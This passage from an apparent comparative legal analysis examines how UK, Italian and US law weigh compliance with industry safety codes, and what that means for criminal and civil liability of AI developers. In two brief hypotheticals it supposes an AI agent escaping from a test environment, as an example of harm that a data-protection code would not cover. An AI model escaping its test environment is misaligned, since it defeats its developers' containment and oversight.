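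Ofcom can also ask a court to order other companies to block a service or stop supplying it. According to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom can start this process only while a breach continues, and an unpaid fine alone is not enough. Recovering fines from foreign sites with no assets in the UK can be difficult.

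Criminal liability arises in two main areas. One is Ofcom's requests for information, where senior managers may commit an offence if they fail to ensure that their company responds properly.

The other is disobeying certain Ofcom decisions. After an investigation, Ofcom can issue a "confirmation decision", in which it finds that a firm broke a duty and can order the firm to take specific steps. Under section 138, a firm commits an offence if it fails, without reasonable excuse, to take certain ordered steps concerning children's safety or child sexual exploitation.

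The code therefore has most of its influence before any criminal trial, when Ofcom decides whether the firm broke its duty. The jury would consider the narrower question of whether the firm did what Ofcom ordered, and would not have to work out what a good platform does to protect children.

Under Slabe's proposed AI offence, by contrast, the harm itself could start a prosecution, and the jury would judge the developer's precautions. The Online Safety Act gives a firm clear warning before it risks a conviction. But this means the criminal law does not punish the first failure, however serious, and that might be the failure that matters with some AI harms.

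### Does the safe harbour turn a minimum into a maximum?

Child-safety groups argue that the safe harbour gives firms no reason to do more than the code recommends. The Online Safety Act Network's *Volume 2 vs. Volume 4 analysis* attributes this to the fact that Ofcom's codes mostly list specific measures instead of the results firms should achieve, and that a firm that takes those measures has complied.

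The problem is clearest when a firm's own risk assessment shows that the code's measures are not enough. Suppose a gaming company finds that adults are using its voice chat to groom children, but the code's measures on grooming cover only text messages. The law requires the company to assess this danger, yet it could follow the code, do nothing about voice chat, and still count as having met its safety duty. Several civil society groups told Ofcom that this outcome went against the whole aim of the Act.

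The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that campaigns on online harm to young people, calls the result of this protection "a ceiling, not a floor" in *A roadmap for a better online future* (2026). It claims that a platform can even weaken its existing safeguards and still comply. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* raises the same fear of a "race to the bottom". A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the incentive was "not to do the best but to do exactly what you are told".

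Airbnb warned Ofcom that firms might adopt a recommended measure instead of investing in a better one. Google and the trade body techUK feared that Ofcom would penalise firms for using alternative measures, and Meta wanted more than one way to qualify for the safe harbour on each measure. These companies have an interest in looser rules, but they described the same incentive as the charities did.

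Ofcom has four replies:

- **It has no choice.** Parliament created the safe harbour, and Ofcom cannot remove it.
- **A catch-all measure would not work.** The Online Safety Act Network wanted the codes to recommend that every service address all the risks it identifies. Ofcom answered that a measure must be clear enough for a provider to know whether it has complied. It also has to judge whether each measure is proportionate, which is impossible if nobody knows what the measure would involve.
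- **The codes already deal with leftover risks.** Ofcom strengthened its measures on governance so that firms have formal reporting and audit processes for managing risks, including those that remain after they have followed the codes.
- **Firms are free to do more.** The safe harbour does not prevent extra measures.

The first reply is legally correct, but it moves the argument to Parliament without answering it. The fourth misses the point, because the critics are asking whether firms will want to do more. The third has some force. A gaming company with a proper audit process would have to report the voice chat problem to its managers, and the record might embarrass the company later, but it could still decide not to fix the problem.

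The second reply is the strongest, and it has support from outside Ofcom. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), Smith argues that people should be able to predict what they must do to obey a law. He says this predictability also protects users, because platforms that are unsure of their duties affect what people can say online.

The Molly Rose Foundation wants to abolish both the safe harbour and the requirement for clear and detailed measures. If Parliament abolished only the requirement for clarity, firms could claim protection for following measures too vague for anyone to tell whether they had been followed. If it abolished only the safe harbour, the codes would remain detailed but would work more like the money-laundering guidance, and a firm that followed them could still be found in breach of its duties.

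Some of Ofcom's measures already specify a result and leave the method to the firm, and others are general, such as setting performance targets for moderation. Ofcom is less likely to prescribe a specific measure when the technology is changing quickly. That would probably apply to most AI safety measures, so a safe harbour for AI developers would be vague from the start.

### Is the Act or the regulator to blame?

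Some people who shaped the Act think Ofcom could do more without any change to section 49. Three of them gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, published in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the government first set out its plans, said the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. Lorna Woods, an academic whose work helped persuade him to base the law on a duty of care, noted that the codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as removing content and checking ages. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft bill, disputed Ofcom's view that platforms have no general obligation to look for illegal content.

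If they are right, Ofcom could recommend more demanding measures now, and a firm would have to take them to keep its safe harbour. The code would still limit how much a firm had to do, though, and Ofcom would have to keep raising that limit as new dangers appeared. Wright himself warned that a fixed list of rules goes out of date almost as soon as it is written.

*Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026) reports Ofcom's finding that the new measures had not significantly changed how many children suffer harm from social media. This does not show that the safe harbour is at fault, because the children's duties had applied for only nine months when Ofcom measured the effect, enforcement was just beginning, and Wright suggested that new harms may be multiplying as fast as the law deals with old ones.

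### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The government has mostly responded by adding measures. In March 2026, the minister Narayan was asked about the Online Safety Act Network's ten-point plan for strengthening the Act. He called the Act one of the most robust systems in the world, agreed that more should be done for children and pointed to a public consultation, but did not mention the safe harbour (Narayan, 2026, *Internet*). In September, the government promised a new Act requiring major technology companies to build protections for children into devices (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026).

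On 16 November 2026 ministers laid amendments to four Ofcom codes before Parliament, along with a new code on technology that searches for illegal content. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, lists the main changes. Ofcom will recommend that relevant services:

- detect child sexual abuse images that nobody has identified before, as well as known ones
- use hash matching against terrorist material
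- ban users who share child sexual abuse content
- take action to keep illegal content out of children's recommended feeds.

These measures were still going through the 40-day period in early December. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using such technology against more kinds of harm. Once the changes take effect, a platform that was fully protected under the old codes will have to add any new measures that apply to it or justify an alternative.

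The courts have said less about the codes. In August 2025 the High Court rejected a challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, but the case concerned which services should face the Act's extra duties, not the effect of following a code.

Chatbots fit the *Online Safety Act 2023* badly. It defines a user-to-user service as one where other users may encounter what a user generates, uploads or shares. A chatbot that only answers one person in private does not obviously meet that definition. The Act applies more easily to a chatbot on a social network, because people can post what it produces. Ofcom (2026) gave an update in October on its investigation into Grok, the chatbot on X.

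Parliament has since amended the Act to let ministers extend it to illegal content made by AI, according to Smith. The government preferred this route to the separate chatbot offence that the House of Lords backed. If ministers extend the Act and Ofcom writes codes for the new rules, AI companies could gain a safe harbour, but only for the duties those rules impose.

### The Information Commissioner's codes

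The Data Protection Act 2018 uses the weaker half of this model. It requires the Information Commissioner to write codes on subjects such as data sharing, direct marketing and the design of online services that children are likely to use. Section 127 of that Act is almost the same as section 50 of the Online Safety Act. Breaking a code does not in itself make anyone liable, but courts, tribunals and the Commissioner must take relevant provisions into account. The codes also go to the Secretary of State and then to Parliament for 40 days.

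The Information Commissioner's children's code has no equivalent of section 49 of the Online Safety Act. A firm that designs an app in line with the code has good evidence that it obeyed data protection law, but the Commissioner or a court could still find that it should have done more. The code can therefore work as a minimum, which is what the child-safety groups want from Ofcom's codes, but it gives firms less certainty.

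A firm may have to deal with both kinds of code at once. A social network that checks ages in the way Ofcom recommends gets a safe harbour for its duty to protect children, but this doesn't cover how it stores the passport scans and selfies it collects, which data protection law governs.

The Commissioner also plans a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, such as software that screens job applicants. While Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, ministers promised to require one, and the Commissioner's office included it in its AI strategy that June. A draft would have no special status in court until it had gone through Parliament. After that, it should have the same effect as the other codes, so courts would have to consider it but would not have to accept that a company following it had obeyed the law. Because the code would cover only the use of personal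 data, a court could consult it about an unfair hiring tool, but it would offer little help in judging whether a developer had done enough to stop an AI agent escaping from a test environment.

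## How does Italian law tie industry codes to a company's criminal defence?

In Italy, a company on trial over a crime by one of its staff can defend itself with procedures based on a trade association's code. The legislation lets associations write these codes but does not specify how courts should treat them. In a ruling published in 2022, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, held that a judge may find such procedures inadequate but must give specific reasons for rejecting what the code recommended.

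### The organisational model defence

Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 makes companies liable for a long list of crimes, including bribery, market manipulation and workplace deaths caused by breaches of safety law. Italian law calls this liability administrative, but criminal courts impose it and usually try the company alongside the person accused. The company is liable only if that person acted in its interest or to its advantage, and not if they acted only for themselves or for a third party.

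The company's defence is its "organisational model", a set of internal rules for preventing the listed crimes. It must identify the activities where those crimes could happen, set procedures for decisions in those areas, control how money is spent and include penalties for anyone who breaks the rules. The company must have adopted the model and effectively applied it before the crime. Adopting one afterwards can reduce the fine but does not lead to an acquittal.

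What the company has to prove depends on who committed the crime. If it was a senior manager, Article 6 clears the company only if it proves four things:

1. Its management had adopted and effectively applied a model suitable for preventing crimes of the kind that occurred.
2. It had given a supervisory body, with independent powers, the job of checking that people followed the model and keeping it up to date.
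3. The manager got round the model by fraud.
4. The supervisory body had not neglected its work.

When more junior staff commit a crime, Article 7 makes the company liable if poor direction or supervision made the crime possible. If the company had a suitable model and applied it effectively, its direction and supervision are not considered poor. Article 7 does not require the company to prove anything, so the prosecution has to prove the failure of supervision.

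If a site clerk at a building firm bribes an official to get a permit, the prosecutor has to show that the firm supervised its clerks badly. If the managing director pays the bribe, the firm has to show that its compliance model was sound and that the director used deception to evade it. The United Kingdom's failure-to-prevent offences don't require a firm to show such deception, so the Italian defence is harder to prove.

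Italian courts deny that Article 6 reverses the burden of proof. The Court of Cassation's full bench took this view in 2014, in a case about a fire that killed seven workers at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin. It reasoned that the prosecution must still prove the crime, the offender's position in the company and the weakness of the company's internal rules. But a company that offers no evidence about its model is unlikely to meet the four conditions, so the practical difference from a reverse burden may be small. Even a company that meets all four loses any profit it made from a senior manager's crime.

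### Codes from trade associations

Under Article 6(3), companies may base their models on codes of conduct written by associations that represent them. The association sends its code to the Ministry of Justice. The Ministry, together with other relevant ministries, then has thirty days to comment on whether the models would be suitable for preventing crimes. Under a ministerial regulation of 2003, the code takes effect if the Ministry makes no comment in that time.

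Officials and journalists nonetheless describe this as approval. Ministero della Giustizia's *Criteri guida per la redazione di codici di comportamento delle associazioni rappresentative* (2025) refers to the Ministry's part in an approval procedure, and QuotidianoPiù (2025) called the Ministry the authority responsible for approving codes. The article of law itself gives the Ministry only a power to make observations. The Ministry's silence could therefore mean that officials examined the code and were satisfied, or that they did not examine it closely. HSE and the Treasury, by contrast, must take a positive decision before a code or guidance gains its status.

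The best-known code is the guidelines that Confindustria, the main Italian employers' federation, first issued in 2002 and last revised in 2021. Under them, a company first maps the activities where someone could commit a listed crime, then designs controls for each. For instance, nobody should run a whole process alone, and staff should document every transaction so that others can check it. For deliberate crimes, the controls are strong enough if a person could get round them only by fraud, which matches the third condition in Article 6.

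Confindustria does not offer a ready-made model, because it thinks examples detached from a particular business would be little use. It says that following its guidelines is important evidence at trial that a model is suitable on paper, but that the judge remains free to decide whether the company really applied it.

### The Impregilo case

Prosecutors accused the chairman and the chief executive of Impregilo, a large construction company, of manipulating the market by giving investors false information about its finances. The company was tried under Decree 231. Its compliance model followed the Confindustria guidelines, so the courts had to decide how much this counted in its defence.

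A judge in Milan cleared Impregilo in 2009, and the appeal court agreed in 2012. The Court of Cassation overturned the acquittal in a ruling published in 2014. It held that a code could still be criticised even though the Ministry had had the opportunity to comment on it, and it doubted that Impregilo's supervisory body had any real power over what senior managers announced. The appeal court then cleared the company again, and the prosecution appealed once more.

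The Court of Cassation heard the final appeal on 11 November 2021 and published its judgment on 15 June 2022. It held that the company was not liable (Borgobello 2022, *Sentenza Impregilo*). The affair had lasted about twenty years.

According to Deloitte's *Cassazione Penale, Sez. VI, 15 giugno 2022, n. 23401*, the court puts compliance with an association's code first among the criteria for judging a company's model. A judge can still find fault with a model that follows a code, but must identify the specific rule for that industry that the company broke. If there is no such rule, the judge must identify the best current knowledge or practice from which the code and the model departed, and that departure must have made the crime possible.

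The court also rejected the idea that the crime itself proves the model failed. Italian lawyers had complained for two decades that judges reasoned this way, which made the defence almost useless. The House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act had the same worry about the word "adequate". The judge must instead ask whether, viewed from before the crime, a better model would have removed or reduced the risk of that kind of crime. Weaknesses in unrelated parts of the model do not count.

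Two other points helped Impregilo. The supervisory body did not have to vet senior managers' announcements in advance, because its job was to monitor how the model worked, not to help run the company. The managers had also evaded the model by fraud, altering information that the company's offices had prepared.

The argument has continued since the ruling. Bianchi, in *Verso un illecito corporativo personale*, criticised the ruling and returned to the question of who bears the burden of proof. Other panels could also depart from the ruling, because it came from an ordinary panel of the court.

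The Italian rule about codes works because judges must give written reasons, which a higher court can check. English juries give no reasons, so nobody could tell whether jurors had found a flaw in the code or just disliked the company. To adopt the rule, English law would need some other control, such as a direction telling the jury what it must be satisfied of before it rejects a defence based on compliance with a code.

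### The presumption for workplace safety models

For deaths and serious injuries at work, Italian legislation goes further and names the standards. Article 30 of Legislative Decree 81 of 2008 lists what a safety model must cover to protect a company under Decree 231, including risk assessment, training, health checks, emergency planning and supervision. The model must also provide for record-keeping, discipline and regular review.

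Article 30(5) then presumes that models built on certain standards meet these requirements "for the corresponding parts". The original version named the 2001 guidelines from UNI (the Italian standards body) and INAIL (the public workplace insurance institute), and the British standard OHSAS 18001:2007. An official advisory committee can add others.

The presumption leaves a good deal open:

- It covers only those parts of Article 30 that the standard also covers. OHSAS 18001, for example, did not require the kind of disciplinary system that Article 30 does, so a company that relied on the standard alone would have had a gap.
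- It concerns the model's design. Suppose a factory's safety system follows a named standard, but its managers remove the guards from a press to speed up production. The factory may have a suitable model, but it has not effectively applied it.
- Article 30 does not specify whether a prosecutor can disprove the presumption.

Naming a document in legislation also ties the law to a particular edition. The international standard ISO 45001 replaced OHSAS 18001 in 2018, but Article 30 still named the old standard until a decree-law changed the reference in October 2025. A company that switched promptly to the new standard therefore did not meet the literal terms of the presumption for years.

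The defence fits negligent crimes awkwardly, because it is hard to see how a manager who carelessly forgot a safety check could have got round the model by fraud. For these crimes, the test in the Confindustria guidelines is instead whether someone broke the model's rules even though the supervisory body was doing its job.

### Italy's new AI offence

Article 24 of Italy's AI Law, Law 132 of 2025, empowered the government to create offences for endangering life, public safety or the security of the state by failing to adopt safety measures for AI systems. The government used this power in Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, which came into force on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). A second decree, which Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* describes,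 followed on 23 October and adapts Italian law to the EU AI Act.

Decree 160 adds Article 437-bis to the Criminal Code. The offence covers the design, training, production, sale and professional use of high-risk AI systems, as defined in the EU AI Act. These include many systems used in critical infrastructure or to screen job applicants. The prosecution must prove that someone failed to adopt suitable technical safety measures or human oversight, and that this created a concrete danger, but it need not prove that anyone was hurt.

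According to the government's report on the June draft, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), deliberate omissions carry one to five years in prison if they endanger individuals, and two to eight if they endanger the public or the state. Grossly negligent omissions are also punishable, but with a lower sentence.

The new offence is on the Decree 231 list, so companies can be liable too. The fine is 600 to 1,000 units, or roughly €155,000 to €1.55 million, and a court can also bar the company from public contracts. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that a company could benefit from an omission by saving money on safety controls or getting its product to market sooner.

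Suppose a product director wants to launch before a competitor, so she releases an emergency-call ranking system without the fallback her engineers recommended. The system then starts putting heart attacks at the back of the queue. The prosecutor would have to prove that the missing fallback put callers in danger and that she acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The company would then need to prove the four conditions in Article 6. Under Slabe's proposal, the prosecution would not have to prove any fault in the precautions. According to Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, the company could be liable even if nobody identified the individual responsible, which matters when many teams and suppliers have worked on one system.

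The draft named no code or technical standard for judging whether measures were suitable. Meta's submission to Parliament, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act* (2026), objected that without a safe harbour, a technical criterion or any reference to harmonised standards, judges would have to decide after the event what a developer should have done. Meta has an obvious interest in a narrower offence, but its description of the text seems accurate. The government does not appear to have filled the gap later. The change to the offence that Rinaldini reports from the final approval in August concerned professional users who deliberately omit human oversight, and NT+ Diritto's summary of the adopted decree mentions no code or standard.

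Rinaldini thinks the duties in the EU AI Act may be a relevant measure of the precautions a company should take. But as Meta pointed out, the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, more than a year after the Italian offence came into force. Until then, a court could treat them only as a sign of what careful companies were already preparing to do.

The government had a domestic example of an offence tied to guidelines in Article 590-sexies of the Criminal Code, on deaths and injuries caused by doctors. Under that article, a doctor whose lack of skill harms a patient can escape punishment if they followed officially published guidelines that suited the case. In its report, the government explains that the gross negligence threshold in the AI offence follows this article. However, the AI offence is not tied to guidelines. The government justifies the threshold partly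 by the number of overlapping national, European and international standards, which it treats as a reason for caution about convicting people rather than as a possible yardstick for their conduct.

Under the draft's civil rules, a court could presume that a company's breach of the AI Act had caused the claimant's harm, but full compliance, even with certification, did not in itself exclude liability. Meta asked for a rebuttable presumption that a compliant company was not at fault.

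Companies could still get a code for AI under Article 6(3) of Decree 231. Article 437-bis is now on the list of offences, so a trade association could write a code on preventing that offence and send it to the Ministry of Justice. A judge who followed the *Impregilo* ruling would then have to give specific reasons for rejecting a compliance model based on the code. The code would have this effect only in the company's own defence, and an engineer or director on trial could use it only as evidence of what was reasonable. It would also have to deal with high-risk systems, whereas the EU Code covers general-purpose AI models, which are not high-risk simply because they are powerful.

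## What weight do industry safety codes carry in United States courts?

In the United States, a jury can find a company careless even though it followed its industry's safety code, and the jury gives no reasons, whereas an Italian judge who rejects a compliance model built on a code must give specific ones. Most of the American rules come from civil negligence claims, in which an injured person must prove that the defendant fell below the standard of care, the conduct expected of a reasonable person or firm in the circumstances. Some legislatures have given codes more weight by turning them into law or by protecting firms that follow them.

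### When a whole industry is careless

In March 1928, a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges that the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing from Virginia towards New York. A tug that heard the radio weather warnings could have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, but neither tug had a working receiver. The trial judge found both tugs unseaworthy for that reason, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932).

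Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually careful practice, but he thought courts must decide for themselves what care requires because a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a new device. Later courts often quote the Second Circuit's statement that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

That line went further than the case needed. Some tug operators already used radio receivers and others did not, so Hand could have sided with the more careful operators without condemning the whole industry. The same reasoning would apply easily to AI. If two leading developers cut their test environments off from the internet and a third does not, the absence of an industry rule would do little to defend the third.

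The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, summarises tort law in its Restatement (Third) of Torts, which courts often follow but are not bound by. According to Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, the Restatement treats compliance with custom as evidence that a defendant was not negligent, because it "confirms that the actor has behaved in an ordinary way". Departing from custom in a way that adds to the risk is evidence of negligence, but neither compliance nor departure is conclusive.

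Medicine is the main exception, since professional custom normally sets the standard for doctors. AI developers might want the same treatment, because jurors know as little about model security as they do about surgery. But courts can defer to doctors' long-established training and practice, while AI developers are still working out their methods and disagree about many of them.

### How a consensus code reaches the jury

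Private bodies write many American safety codes. ASTM International publishes standards for materials and products, including steel and playground equipment. The National Fire Protection Association writes the National Electrical Code, among others. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) mostly accredits other organisations and approves the standards they produce. These are called consensus codes because committees that include manufacturers, users and officials have to agree on the text.

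A lawyer who wants to show a jury an industry safety code may run into the rule against hearsay, which generally bars out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true. The people who wrote the code are not testifying, so nobody can cross-examine them.

In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), the Supreme Court of New Jersey clearly explained how to get round this objection. In 1958, workers were using a crane and a wire sling to move part of a huge paper-making machine at a mill. A cable slipped out of its clips and the load fell, killing Robert McComish and injuring Robert Toman. The men who made the sling had used thinner cable than they should have, and had fastened each end with only two clips, which were too big for it.

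An engineer testified for the victims that safe practice required at least three clips of the right size. He cited manuals from a wire rope manufacturer and several branches of the armed forces, which called for three or four. The trial ended in awards of $160,000 for McComish's death and $16,500 for Toman's injuries. An appeals court then ordered a new trial against Beloit, the machine's manufacturer, because it considered the manuals hearsay.

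The state's Supreme Court restored the awards. It reasoned that a textbook is usually one expert's opinion, while a safety code "ordinarily represents a consensus of opinion" across a significant part of an industry. It attached some conditions:

- An expert has to identify the code as a record of generally accepted practice.
- The jury may use it to see how experienced people do the job, but not as an absolute measure of due care.
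- The judge decides whether jurors see the whole code or only an extract.
- A party that had no warning of the code must get time to check whether other passages qualify the ones its opponent has chosen.

The reasoning fits an ANSI standard better than it fits the manuals in the case, because one manufacturer's handbook is hardly an industry consensus. A court that took "consensus" seriously might admit a code that several AI developers had agreed on with outside experts, but be more doubtful about one company's safety policy offered as proof of what its rivals should have done.

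The court acknowledged that other states excluded codes as hearsay but called their view unrealistic. It preferred decisions such as a 1929 Alabama case in which a witness described the National Electrical Code as the "interior wireman's Bible". Federal courts have since adopted a compromise. Once an expert has shown that a publication is reliable, lawyers can read passages to the jury but cannot give jurors the document as an exhibit.

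States also disagree about how much weight safety codes carry in claims that a product was defective, where the maker's care may not be at issue. In 2023 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that stopped a scaffold maker from telling jurors that its scaffold met industry and federal standards. That evidence might have distracted them from judging the scaffold itself.

Even an undisputed industry code may not persuade a court. In Missouri, a court can disregard unchallenged evidence of custom if it finds that the custom requires less than ordinary care, according to vLex's *Industry Custom* (2017).

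### Do voluntary AI frameworks already count?

The nearest American equivalent to a consensus code for AI is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that such voluntary standards already carry legal force, because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and can use a standard to decide what is reasonable.

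Kierans and colleagues are right that a court could admit the NIST framework, but it would probably have only modest influence. The manuals in *McComish* specified the number, size and spacing of the clips, so a juror could see that the sling was wrong. The NIST framework mostly describes how an organisation should manage risk, and two companies could both follow it while running very different tests. Kierans and colleagues themselves want it to give more guidance on documenting risk decisions and on avoiding "strategic overlooking", a term from research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster.

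They also argue that good records help careful developers, citing research in which judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field agreed that thorough documentation can reduce liability. Good records would help a developer in the same way under a rule that required it to prove its precautions.

### When a legislature turns a code into law

A private code has no legal force until a legislature or regulator adopts it, as many states and cities have done with the National Electrical Code. Breaking an adopted code means breaking the law, and in most states this is enough to prove negligence. This rule is called negligence per se.

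Suppose a guest dies in a hotel fire after the owner padlocked an exit, contrary to the fire code. If the code is only a private standard, an expert has to explain why it reflects good practice, and the jury could still decide that the owner took reasonable care. If the state has adopted the code as law, violating it can be enough to prove negligence. Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), the law must be designed to prevent this type of accident and to protect people like the victim, and a rule about fire exits does both. The family would still have to prove that the padlock caused the death.

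Section 15 excuses a violation if the owner took reasonable care to comply, had no way of knowing the relevant facts, or faced a confusing law, or if obeying the law would have been more dangerous than breaking it. It does not list using a method that was only as safe as the one in the code as an excuse. British employers have more freedom because of the equivalence route in section 17 of the health and safety Act, but that section applies in criminal trials, while negligence per se applies in claims for damages.

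Not every state follows the rule. In New Jersey, breaking a safety statute is usually only evidence of negligence. New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.10I*, part of the state's model jury directions, cites a landlord who failed to fit deadbolts required by statute. In a 2015 decision on trench work, the state's highest court took the same view of federal workplace safety rules and added that breaking an industry standard does not conclusively prove negligence (New Jersey Courts).

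Legislatures usually adopt a particular edition of a code, partly because letting a private body change the law by revising its code raises constitutional doubts. The law can therefore lag behind the current edition. Italian law, for example, kept referring to a safety standard that had gone out of use.

### Why following the code rarely ends a case

Proving that a defendant broke a code helps an injured person much more than following the code helps a defendant. According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, courts treat legal standards as minimum levels of safety, so a breach shows that the defendant fell below the minimum, while compliance shows only that the defendant met it. Critics have asked legislatures and courts to give compliance more weight, but the American Law Institute declined to do so when it restated the law on defective products.

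Jury instructions reflect the same approach. New Mexico instructs jurors that compliance with industry codes "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive" (NMOneSource). In an older Florida case cited in *McComish*, a power company had hung its lines at the minimum height set by the National Electrical Safety Code. The jury could count this in the company's favour, but it was not a complete defence.

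There are good reasons not to treat compliance with a code as conclusive. A company may know of a danger that the code does not address, as with HSE's codes, and Hand's remark about lagging industries applies to code committees as well as to tug owners. But this means a company can spend heavily to follow the best available code and still lose because a jury thinks it should have done one more thing.

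In *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, Geistfeld (2014) identifies three doctrines that connect regulation with negligence claims: negligence per se, the regulatory compliance defence and preemption. He notes that many scholars consider these doctrines muddled. Preemption, under which federal law overrides state law, gives a company the strongest protection because it can block the claim altogether.

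### Ohio, Texas and Colorado

Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a business can defeat a negligence claim over a data breach by proving that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. When the framework's publisher revises it, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

If hackers steal patient records from a chain of clinics and the clinics prove that their programme conformed, they win the negligence claim even if a jury might have wanted stronger passwords. They can still face other claims, such as breach of contract with their patients. The Act does not set a minimum standard, so a business without a programme is not negligent for that reason alone. Ohio therefore rewards compliance without penalising departure, the reverse of section 17. But whether a programme "reasonably conformed"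 can be disputed, especially when the framework describes goals and leaves the methods to the business.

Texas mentions a NIST document in its AI law but gives companies much less than Ohio does. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the aim of inciting suicide or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can enforce these bans, and must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured and $40,000 a day for one that continues.

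One of the two protections in Section 552.105 of the Texas Act is a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care. It applies to everyone, whether or not they followed a framework. The presumption may matter little, because most of the Act's bans concern what a company intended, not how careful it was.

The other protects a company that discovers its own violation. The company cannot be liable if it learned of the violation through user feedback, through testing or by following state guidelines. If it learned of the violation through an internal review, it must also substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. NIST's document therefore matters only for internal reviews, and a company that found the violation through testing could ignore it. Read literally, the provision does not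 require the company to fix the violation.

Colorado went further but later retreated. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), on discrimination by high-risk AI systems, gave a company a defence if it found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The company could instead comply with a comparable framework or one that the attorney general had designated. It had to prove all this, and the defence applied only when the attorney general sued. In a claim by a rejected job applicant, the same compliance would have been ordinary evidence.

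In May 2026 Colorado repealed its AI Act and replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the NIST defence. A company gets 60 days to cure most violations, but complying with the new law is expressly no defence to claims under other laws. The old defence made more sense when companies had a broad duty of care and needed to know what satisfied it. The new duties mostly concern notices, records and human review, and a company doesn't need a framework to tell whether it has met them.

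### Frontier AI laws and the FRONTIER Act

California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but neither law gives companies a safe harbour for following an industry code. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how it draws on national and international standards and industry best practice, and follow it. The state can penalise a developer for breaking the commitments in its framework, but the law does not specify how strong those commitments must be. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027. The Illinois legislature has passed a similar bill that adds independent audits, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

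The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require transparency reports, incident reports and audits. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it avoids writing technical standards into law. Instead, the government would license independent organisations to check whether each very large developer has a framework that would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the developer followed it.

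A jury could find this kind of judgement useful, because an outside expert would have assessed the company on trial before any harm occurred. Unless Congress gave it a special status, though, it would be ordinary evidence. Its value would also depend on how independent the verifiers were, since a verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. IAPP reports that an earlier draft would have shielded verifiers from liability, which would have removed one reason for them to be strict.

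The bill would also let the government issue emergency orders restricting a dangerous model. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying such an order, and criminal liability for wilful violations. As with Ofcom's confirmation decisions, the criminal charge would follow from defying an official order. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk.

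The FRONTIER Act is not yet law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Over the summer, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

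### Compliance programmes in criminal cases

American companies generally cannot use a good compliance programme as a defence to a crime that an employee commits in the course of their work. The programme matters mainly when prosecutors decide whether to charge the company and when judges sentence it.

Federal judges must consult the United States Sentencing Guidelines, though they do not have to follow them. For a company, the guidelines start with a base fine and apply minimum and maximum multipliers that depend on a culpability score. The score starts at five points, and an effective compliance programme takes off three. If the base fine is $10 million and nothing else affects the score, the programme lowers the range from $10 million to $20 million down to $4 million to $8 million.

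The guidelines list what an effective programme needs, including written standards, oversight by directors, training, monitoring and discipline. Failure to prevent the crime does not necessarily mean that the programme was ineffective. The British debate about the word "adequate" concerned the same problem. Industry codes matter because, under the official commentary, a company's failure to follow applicable industry practice counts against its programme, though the commentary does not promise credit to a company that did follow such practice.

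Courts have hardly ever given the three-point reduction. The Sentencing Commission counted about a dozen recipients among the nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced over three decades. The companies most likely to deserve it may avoid conviction, but the reduction still offers little practical guidance on what counts as an effective compliance programme.

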